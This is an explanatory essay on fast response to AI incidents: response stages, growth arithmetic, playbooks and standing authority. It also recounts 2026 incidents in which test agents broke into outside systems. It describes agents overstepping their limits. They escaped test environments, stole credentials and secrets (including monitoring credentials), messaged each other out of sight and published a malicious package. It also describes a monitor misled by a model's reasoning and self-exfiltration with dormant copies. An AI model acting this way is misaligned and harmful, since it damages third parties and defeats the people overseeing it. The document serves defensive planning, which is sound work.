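# Pre-authorized plans, standing powers and exercises for fast AI incident response

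## Where time is lost between the first sign and containment

AI incident response is the work of noticing, stopping and repairing harm that an AI system does, or that someone does with one. Most of its methods come from computer security, where organisations have long kept response teams and written plans for break-ins and outages. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little human supervision, strain those methods, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a company needs to convene a meeting. Governments and developers have therefore begun to settle some questions ahead of time: who may switch a system off, on what evidence, and whom to call. Official US guidance from October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or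 test highly capable agents. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA works on the security of civilian networks.)

The four main forms of preparation are written plans, powers granted beforehand, named contacts in other organisations, and exercises. Each requires money and attention, and some carry risks, such as needlessly shutting down a service that hospitals or banks depend on. Preparation saves time, but how much depends on where the organisation was losing it before.

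### Six stages

Existing frameworks divide incident response differently. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to cyber incidents, divides the response itself into detect, respond and recover. The October guidance uses prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chinese emergency law has four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. A Chinese standards committee has adopted the same four for generative AI. These lists work well for assigning duties but less well for timing, because they group the decision to act with everything that follows it under "response". Using six narrower stages separates that decision from the later steps.

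| Stage | It ends when | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | a monitor or a person registers something odd | automated monitors, analysts, sometimes an outsider |
| Recognise | someone concludes that it is an incident | incident handlers |
| Report | the news reaches those who can act on it | handlers, managers, contacts in other organisations |
| Decide | someone with authority orders action | a duty officer, an executive, an official or a court |
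| Execute | the order takes effect on the systems | engineers, cloud and internet providers |
| Verify | checks show that the activity has stopped | handlers, outside investigators |

In a hypothetical case, an agent in a company's test environment starts probing someone else's computers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A monitor flags the traffic within minutes, which ends the first stage. Nobody looks at the alert until Monday, when an analyst checks the agent's instructions and finds that no one asked for this. The analyst needs three hours to reach the executive who can halt the test, and the executive takes a day to consult the lawyers. An engineer then revokes the agent's passwords, which takes ten minutes and is the only step most people would think of as shutting down the AI. The team spends the rest of the week checking whether the agent left anything running elsewhere.

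Nelson and colleagues assign incident handlers, who may be staff or contractors, to confirm that an incident has occurred and rank its urgency. Leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. A cloud or internet provider sees many customers at once, so it may spot malicious activity before any of them does. Its contract may also allow it to deactivate services to contain an incident.

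Response time is the time from the start of an incident to its containment, and in the simplest case it is a sum:

response time = detect + recognise + report + decide + execute + verify

The *decision delay*, which includes time spent on reporting, runs from recognising an incident to an order to act from someone with authority. The *execution delay* runs from that order to its effect on the systems concerned. Shortening the decision delay does not shorten the execution delay. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that even if US authorities decided to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Officials might not be able to locate the system, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and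 colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Adding up the time spent on each stage overstates the total when stages overlap. If a company needs six hours to brief its cloud provider and ten hours to reach its own decision, doing both at once takes ten hours, and a faster briefing saves no time. Engineers can likewise prepare a shutdown while executives are still debating it. Only shortening the longest chain of dependent steps speeds up the response, which is a reason to record the time each stage takes, as public-health agencies do when they set separate targets for detecting, notifying and responding to outbreaks.

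Verification can also send a team back to an earlier stage. Nelson and colleagues count estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of the work, and warn that a superficial search may leave the incident running indefinitely on machines nobody checked. With AI systems the problem may be worse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, raises the possibility that a system under containment could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when restrictions ease. (Gruetzemacher uses "verification" for an earlier step, confirming that the incident is real, which falls under "recognise" here.)

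### Misuse, failure and loss of control

Recognising an incident includes working out what kind it is, because that determines who needs to be told. In *misuse*, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and the response involves account suspensions and the police. In a *system failure*, the software does its job badly, for example by inventing a fact or deleting the wrong file, but its operator can still stop it. In *loss of control*, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. This definition follows Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND.

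Other sources define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people passively cede it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a consensus definition that policymakers could use and found none.

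People learn whether control is recoverable only by trying to recover it, so someone on duty cannot use a definition that depends on recoverability to decide when to start responding. Gruetzemacher adopts the strict version on purpose, to plan for catastrophes that might justify switching off networks or power. The October guidance has a term better suited to the first hour, "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for the most capable systems). It refers to an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, which distinguishes a control incident from misuse.

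Misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, and the Singapore document mentions people who deliberately release highly agentic systems. Early on, an analyst may see only traffic from an agent that nobody remembers approving, which could be misuse, loss of control or both. If responders wait to find out which it is before acting, they delay containment.

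### What a delay costs when the threat grows

A delay of two days is a nuisance if the harm stays the same size. It is another matter if the number of compromised machines or running copies keeps doubling. Let N₀ be the number at the start, d the doubling time, and T the time that passes before containment. Then

N(T) = N₀ × 2^(T/d)

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive exponential growth from a simple model in which each agent tries to set up more agents. Each attempt takes time τ and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the population is lost to detection, shutdown or lack of resources. The population at time t is then N(t) = N(0) × exp[(κq − μ)t/τ]. It grows only if κq is larger than μ, and its doubling time is d = τ ln 2/(κq − μ).

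Suppose, as an illustration not based on a real incident, that attempts to spread take 6 hours and succeed 30% of the time, each success adds two agents, and a quarter of the population drops out every 6 hours. The population then doubles about every 12 hours. Suppose also that an order comes 48 hours after the incident is recognised, and that preparation could cut this to 4 hours. Starting from 100 copies and ignoring every other stage, there would be 1,600 copies to deal with after 48 hours and 126 after 4 hours, a ratio of about 12.7. With a doubling time of one day, the ratio falls to 3.6. With a doubling time of 7 days, it is about 1.2 (122 copies against 102), and the organisation might reasonably prefer to spend the two days checking before it acts.

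The same arithmetic suggests a use for partial measures. If defenders in the first example could raise the loss rate from 25% to about 57% per interval, for example by cancelling stolen credentials, the doubling time would increase from 12 hours to roughly a week. That would give them time to make the slow decision, though it would not contain the incident.

A faster decision matters less when detection is slow. If an incident ran for 90 days before anyone noticed it, a 48-hour decision brings the total to 92 days, and cutting the decision to 4 hours shortens the whole response by about 2%. With a 7-day doubling time, a single copy would have become some 7,400 by day 90. Noticing it one week earlier would have halved that number, a larger reduction than any faster decision could achieve. With a 12-hour doubling time, the formula gives 2^180 copies, far more than there are computers to run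 them. Before then, the threat would run out of machines or grow so conspicuous that someone noticed. Growth that fast therefore cannot continue through a long undetected period, and a quick decision helps most against a threat that spreads fast and is found early. Detection times are known for some of the AI agent incidents of 2026, and they partly show how often real cases fit that description.

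Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge such limits. They call their theory a toy and disclaim precise predictions, and their basic equation assumes that compute, credentials and recruitable systems never become scarce. They add that if agents collaborate, their chance of success may rise with their number. In that case, a population below a threshold size would shrink, while a larger one would grow rapidly. Responders would then need to push the population back below the threshold rather than find every copy at once, but this would get harder by the hour once the population was growing.

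A doubling time of hours is at least conceivable. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had a freely downloadable model hack and copy itself through three machines in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes. However, they had prepared those machines with easy weaknesses, and a chain of three copies doesn't measure a growth rate. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, in which case most of the delay would come from recognising it. Gruetzemacher thinks some types of loss of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles.

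### Which stage each measure should shorten

A *playbook* is a written response plan that sets out who does what under stated conditions. One official example is CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which grew out of a presidential order for "a standard set of operational procedures" covering civilian federal agencies. Playbooks should mainly reduce the time spent recognising, reporting and deciding, because staff no longer have to work out during an incident who is responsible. In AI incidents, responsibilities depend on the organisation's position. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes a company that runs an AI system, which may have to disable an application or call its provider, from a company attacked with AI, which needs help with attribution and with law enforcement.

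Every playbook needs a *trigger*, an observable condition that activates a plan or permits the use of a power. "The agent has opened a connection outside its test network" could be a trigger, but "the agent is dangerous" is too open to argument. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Without a trigger, a playbook saves little time because people still have to argue about whether it applies.

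*Standing authority* is a legal or organisational power to act that exists before the emergency and needs no new approval. It should shorten the decide stage. One form is delegated shutdown authority, which lets a named role, perhaps the engineer on call, stop a system without asking superiors first. Nelson and colleagues say that an incident policy normally states which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They also suggest that organisations consider letting internet and cloud providers contain certain attacks automatically on their behalf.

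Gruetzemacher would go further for accidental loss of control, such as when automated systems interact faster than people can follow. The proposal is to use circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, modelled on trading halts in stock markets. These would reduce the decision delay to almost nothing. Against a system that actively resists, Gruetzemacher wants deliberate, authorised steps instead, because the later ones include shutting down critical infrastructure. Some of the decision delay is therefore useful, because it gives people time to find out if the alarm was false.

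A *standing contact* is a named, reachable person or desk in another organisation, with agreed rules for what the two sides may share and request. It should shorten reporting, as well as execution when someone else owns the machines that must be switched off. It may also help with detection if the other organisation notices the problem first and knows whom to call. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly argues that improvising a response from scratch would probably take too long in an AI crisis, so governments should prepare options in advance and use existing channels between technical experts and policymakers.

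In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions in a fictional incident, which can reveal that a phone number is missing or that two executives each think the other is in charge. In a live drill, staff carry out the real procedure on real or duplicate systems, so it can be timed. Either kind of exercise may shorten any stage that people rehearse, provided the organisation then fixes what went wrong. Detection benefits least, because participants in most exercises learn at the start that something has happened.

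## How long the AI agent incidents of 2026 took to find and stop

In the AI agent incidents of 2026, the people who could have stopped the agents often did not know there was anything to stop. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had entered real computer systems belonging to others. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can attack practice targets. For these tests, the developer leaves out the safeguards included in customers' versions and relies on a practice environment with no internet access.

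OpenAI has published a technical report that gives many times to the minute. Anthropic described three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in a September alignment assessment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes an acknowledgement that Meta's models hacked real systems before release. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Meta and Google cases show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they lack dates for access, discovery and containment, so they cannot show which stage was slow.

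| Incident | Start | Detection | Notification | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, on Hugging Face's systems | 11 July: first confirmed access to production data | by 13 July | 16 July: public notice | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts network access |
| The same agents, on OpenAI's side | 26 June: agents take over an internal server; 8 July: they reach the internet | 27 June: alert, no stop; 19 July: alert, then a stop | 20 July: OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 19 July: stopping begins; 29 July: last related model shut down |
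| Anthropic's first three incidents (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, a research model) | earliest in April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached on 30 July | runs had already ended; Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | after the August discovery | run had ended when its token budget ran out |

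### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's record, agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and first ran a command there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Their last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. That time comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the report Hugging Face released two weeks later. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours from the first extraction to the last action.

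Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or pieced them together in time. At least part of the delay therefore came from people not recognising the attack after the tools had detected signs of it. The weekend may have added to the delay. About two-thirds of the 17,600 actions in the timeline fell on the Saturday and Sunday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that a serious alert would now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face was faster at working out what the agents had done. It used AI to analyse the logs and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days, even though the commercial models it tried first had refused the task.

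OpenAI took longer to find out what its own agents were doing. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had kept them out for almost six days. OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On this count, detection took 98% of the time between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI beginning to stop them.

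Those hours still mattered because the agents gained more access during them. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own storage, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine outside their assigned container. OpenAI's timeline does not show how much of the afternoon responders spent working out what the alert meant and how much they spent deciding to stop, so the delay cannot be divided among the recognise, report and decide stages.

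Counting from an earlier alert gives a different answer. On 27 June, a day after agents had taken over an internal server that supplies software packages, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The failure was one of decision if they understood that this was an incident, or of recognition if they took it for odd but harmless test behaviour. Either way, detection had taken about a day, and a better monitor would have given the staff the same information.

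OpenAI's next response was quick but did not contain the problem. Heavy agent activity knocked out the server late on 4 July. The company opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running by 01:16 the next morning. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet just after midnight. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Responders had noticed those messages on 27 June, and another internal team had seen similar activity in late May. Internal reporting failed first, and then OpenAI restarted the tests before anyone had verified what the agents could still do.

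A stop on 27 June would have ended that run, but OpenAI might have restarted the evaluation, as it did on 7 July, with much the same result. A stop would have helped most if OpenAI had used the time to investigate.

The shutdown continued after 19 July. OpenAI blocked new launches of the evaluation by 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down all known workloads of the research models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The report gives dates for these shutdowns but not for the orders behind them, so it is unclear how much of the ten days was spent making decisions and how much was spent carrying them out. Some of the later steps may have been precautions that nobody thought necessary on the first day.

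Notification depended partly on luck. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Other victims waited longer. Agents had been using an account on another service since 9 July, but Fortune (2026) reported that in late July OpenAI was still promising to notify the owners of the services where its models had broken into accounts.

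Any total also depends on the starting date. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, examined about 1,200 agents over 7–13 July. OpenAI had set that period, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's list of events goes back to April and includes unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the stop on 19 July.

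### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records of past evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, before it had confirmed any intrusion. By Friday 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third.

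The earliest of the three dated from April, so detection took at least 84 days, counted to the start of the search. The decision to pause internal tests took less than a day, but it was unusually easy because the pause did not interrupt any service that outsiders relied on. Notification took three days.

The search was fast but incomplete. In August, while collecting records for a METR review, Anthropic came across runs that the first scan had missed, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Detection had taken at least six months in that case. The company then scanned some 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else of similar severity. (The four do not include a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)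 mentions.)

Despite these long delays, the agents were not loose for months. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and all had ended before Anthropic knew about them. No responder stopped any of the runs that Anthropic describes in detail. Mythos 5's session timed out. Opus 4.7 gave up after it lost access to its target. The research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped, though when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times and carried on until it had used up its token budget. This was a failure of execution, though the request to stop came from the model rather than a person.

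The affected organisations did not know that someone had taken credentials or read personal data until they were notified months later. Anyone trying to interrupt the agents would have had 10 to 34 hours to do so. A duty officer with full power to halt the tests would have made no difference unless an alert arrived in that time.

### Whether detection was the slow stage

In these cases, people took days or months to learn of the activity or understand what it meant, then less than a day to begin stopping it. Anthropic's incidents support the view that detection took most of the time. The Hugging Face intrusion supports it only if detection includes interpreting alerts, and OpenAI's alert of 27 June is evidence against it.

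The evidence for a fast takedown comes from one software package. During its run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Anthropic at one point put the delay at about 90 minutes, but on 10 September corrected this to less than an hour, which covers detection, decision and execution. The removal did not depend on knowing that an AI system was responsible.

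Even so, 15 systems had installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's database. Although PyPI removed the harmful file quickly, the agent kept running and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its July review. Other packages may also take longer to remove. PyPI quarantined a malicious release of LiteLLM, which had about 1,700 installations a minute, 2 hours 32 minutes after it was uploaded (PyPI, 2026).

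Both developers have since tried to shorten the early stages. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. On-call teams are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless someone saw a need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it made this estimate already knowing the signs of that attack.

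Anthropic's tests are a reason for caution about such estimates, because they show that an earlier alert depends on what information the monitor receives and how easily the agent's reasoning misleads it. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

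The five incidents with usable dates are too few to establish how long detection usually takes, and they are not independent. The same outside partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The sample may also lean towards slow detection, since a company that halts a suspicious run within minutes has little to disclose. Most of the reported times come from the companies whose models were involved, and those companies also chose which events to include.

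The cases provide even less evidence about an agent that spreads by copying itself. Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single instance of Claude that didn't try to coordinate with others. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, but their number depended on how many runs OpenAI started. On Hugging Face's side, noze describes software that restarted itself across eleven machines, but the agents directing the attack ran in OpenAI's evaluations. None of the cases involved a self-sustaining population of agents or provides a doubling time for the growth formula. OpenAI could prevent new agents from starting by ending its own tests, but that would not work against copies running on other people's computers.

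## What a pre-written AI response plan contains

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about their agents in time to act on it, but they let the run continue. A response plan lets an organisation make part of that decision in advance, when nobody is tired or worried about losing a week of test results. Many organisations have such plans for ransomware and stolen passwords, but Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that not many have updated them for AI incidents.

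### The parts of a plan

A plan starts by listing its triggers and the action that follows each one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to write down their intended responses to defined scenarios and to build systems that enforce them automatically. They also recommend criteria for *near-misses*, events that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The events behind the June alert were probably more than a near-miss under the agencies' October definition, because the agents had already taken over an internal server that nobody had told them to touch.

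A plan uses severity levels to match the force of the response to the evidence. The three agencies want developers to score severity, but they leave defining the scores to future work, so for now each developer has to invent its own scale. A usable scale would rely on facts that responders can check in the first hour, such as whether the agent has left the developer's machines, holds working passwords or has copied itself. Total damage is a poor basis because nobody knows it until later.

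Plans usually assign decisions to roles instead of individuals, with deputies who take over if the first person doesn't answer. Suppose each of three people answers within ten minutes 80% of the time. If their absences were independent, at least one would answer in that time 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). People tend to be away at the same time on public holidays, so the real figure would be lower unless the organisation keeps a duty roster.

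In government, the category of an emergency often determines who leads the response. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) gives the example of Australia, where the cybersecurity minister leads on events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials who handled it as a cyber incident would start with the wrong experts.

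The actions a plan permits depend on what the organisation controls. *AI Security Priorities* lists several for companies that provide AI models: cutting off a customer's access, isolating the servers that run a model, freezing further training, rolling back to an earlier version known to be safe, and restricting what agents may do. Each has side effects. Rolling back a model, for example, may break services that customers have built on it, so the plan should record who those customers are.

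A plan needs a separate deadline for telling whoever can switch the system off, much shorter than the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. Even 24 hours is too long for containment when a threat doubles every 12 hours. The plan also needs a communication channel that the agent cannot read. After agents have taken over internal servers, as OpenAI's did, responders should not assume that the company's chat system is private.

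The plan should name a separate decision-maker for returning systems to service, because the team whose tests have stopped has an interest in restarting them. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before neutralising the threat brings back the original danger, and proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The final part of the plan is a review, for which Zhang and colleagues recommend *blameless postmortems*, investigations that look for failures without punishing the people involved, so that those closest to the incident have less reason to hide what happened.

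### A worked example

The plan below is an invented example, and its time limits are guesses at what a well-staffed developer could manage. In the scenario, late on a Friday, a monitor shows that an agent from a developer's tests has rented a machine from an outside cloud company and is running commands on it. The developer does not control the machine.

| Trigger | Decision-maker | Action | Time limit |
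|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show a test agent running commands on a machine outside the developer's accounts | Engineer on call | Save the logs, suspend the test, revoke the agent's passwords and its access to the developer's model | 15 minutes after the alert |
| Nobody has shown that the alert is false | Incident commander, or a deputy after 10 minutes without an answer | Declare level 2; ask the cloud company to copy the machine's disk and memory, then disconnect it | 30 minutes after the alert |
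| The cloud company has not confirmed that the machine is disconnected | Executive on call | Call a senior contact there; inform the national cyber agency | 2 hours after the alert |
| A copy of the model or a second rented machine turns up | Executive on call | Declare level 3; send identifying details to other cloud companies | 1 hour after the discovery |
| All known machines are off and checks find no further activity | Head of security, who does not run the tests | Allow tests to resume with narrower permissions | No sooner than 72 hours after the last activity |
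| The incident is closed | Reviewer from another team | Reconstruct the timeline and revise the triggers | 14 days after closure |

The engineer does not have to judge whether the agent is dangerous. The effect of the first action, revoking access, depends on where the model runs. If the rented machine holds only a script that sends requests back to the developer's model, revoking access stops the agent within 15 minutes. If the agent has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine powerful enough to run them, it can keep running after access is revoked, and the developer needs the cloud company's help to stop it. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

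Gruetzemacher calls the early part of such an escape the "self-exfiltration window", when the system has got out but still depends on machines that people can identify and has not yet built up spares. With a 12-hour doubling time, the number of copies would grow by about 12% in the two hours before the executive steps in. If the alert went unanswered from Friday at 9 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m., the number would grow 32-fold.

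The second action is only a request, because the 30-minute limit requires the developer to ask but does not require the cloud company to comply. The developer is not the customer renting the machine, and the cloud company may reasonably want proof before it disconnects someone. A plan written by one organisation cannot remove that delay unless the other has agreed to its part beforehand.

Copying the disk and memory before wiping the machine takes some time, but wiping it first could destroy the only record of what the agent did. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) makes preserving evidence the top priority for the first six hours. The paper is an early draft meant to attract criticism. Its time periods mark shifts in emphasis, so it does not rule out containment during those hours. Putting copying and wiping into one request, in that order, avoids an argument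 about which matters more.

The 72-hour wait is the weakest part of the example because a quiet network does not rule out the dormant copies Gruetzemacher warns of. A small program could reactivate them when news reports show containment easing. Before approving a restart, the head of security would need other evidence, such as payment records showing whether the agent had rented anything else.

### What the published documents settle in advance

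Five sets of documents come up often in discussions of AI emergencies, and none would let a duty officer fill in the whole table above. The first is the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 after two tabletop exercises. (The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is CISA's partnership with companies and other governments.) Two more are RAND's report by Somani and colleagues (2025) and *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The other two are Gruetzemacher's framework and China's national emergency plan of February 2025, with the technical guidelines that followed it.

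| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | How companies and agencies can share information about AI-related cyber incidents | Whether a company shares anything, since sharing is voluntary; who may stop a system, and when |
| Somani and colleagues | Which tasks fall to governments, developers and researchers | The threshold for an emergency response |
| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees of loss of control; checks on an agent's tools and permissions | The steps of an emergency response |
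| Gruetzemacher | Containment measures for three severity classes; the order of containment, neutralisation and recovery | How to detect and confirm an incident; which officials authorise each step |
| China's plan and guidelines | AI as a recognised type of emergency; ten incident categories, four severity levels, four phases | Much of the technical implementation; measures specific to catastrophic incidents |

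The JCDC playbook is the most practical of these for communications, because it concerns real organisations that already exchange warnings. It does not help with the decision to stop an agent. Because it covers cybersecurity, it suits incidents in which someone attacks an AI system, or uses one in an attack, better than incidents in which an AI system submits unauthorised forms to a government.

Somani and colleagues go into more detail on escalation and containment, recommending that developers set well-defined escalation protocols, rehearse them, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. This is sound guidance, but each developer would still have to write its own plan.

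Stix and colleagues distinguish *deviation*, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from *bounded* loss of control, which is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and ranges up to human extinction. They separate the first two partly by the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Analysts can apply that threshold to past or invented cases, but a duty officer on the first night of an incident has no damage estimate. Their advice on prevention is more useful to responders. They want developers to review where an agent will operate, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them, and to cut each to the minimum. An incident commander could also use an up-to-date record of those permissions to see which passwords to revoke. For emergencies, Stix and colleagues call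 for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but do not provide one.

Gruetzemacher offers the most detail on containment. Class 0 covers measures up to the shutdown of a single facility, class 1 extends to cloud regions and networks, and class 2 to power and production. However, the framework defines each class by the response that the incident merits. Class 1 is for incidents severe enough to justify significant restrictions on infrastructure, so an official can't use the class to decide whether to shut down a network, because choosing the class already requires that decision. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries are grey. Class 2 also requires very high confidence that the threat is real, which Gruetzemacher doubts anyone could obtain quickly.

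China has gone further than any other country in officially planning for AI emergencies. Its national plan lists AI security among areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Strategist describes China as the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis, which is generous for a plan that only lists AI security as one such area. The operational detail is in guidelines that a standards committee issued in September 2025 for providers of generative AI services. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out responses for each phase.

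Zhang and colleagues call China's preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped and note that existing rules mainly target harmful content and security breaches. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. They also suggest that cloud companies and authorities jointly monitor for signs of an AI system copying itself. Most of their proposals concern prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

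### Plans from AI developers

Most of the documents that developers publish are *frontier safety policies*, which set out what a company will do if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Like a response plan, such a policy has a trigger and a promised action, but the trigger is a test result and the company may have weeks to respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies state conditions for halting deployment plans. Halting a release is a different task from finding and stopping an agent already running.

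A plan can have a trigger and still leave the decision for later. Under Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. That is reasonable for a model still in testing. In an emergency, the approval would add to the decision delay unless the council had already approved a first action.

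One developer has something closer to a response plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety practices, credits it with a documented emergency plan that has a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI's new rule also specifies a first action, which is to pause the work if a serious alert is not dismissed within 30 minutes.

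A company can rewrite its own commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone may fall behind others that don't. A commitment to contain one test run is much easier to keep, so the same pressure should be weaker there, though OpenAI's decision to continue in June suggests that it does not disappear.

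### The trigger problem

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, identifies triggers using a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. In this method, an *indicator* is a development that analysts decide beforehand to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. The institute proposes seven indicators for loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a goal the system learned wrongly in training, and drift in behaviour.

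Some of these behaviours are easier to turn into triggers than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition appears in logs as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission. Scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, is harder because someone has to interpret signs such as missing or invented reasoning before the plan can start.

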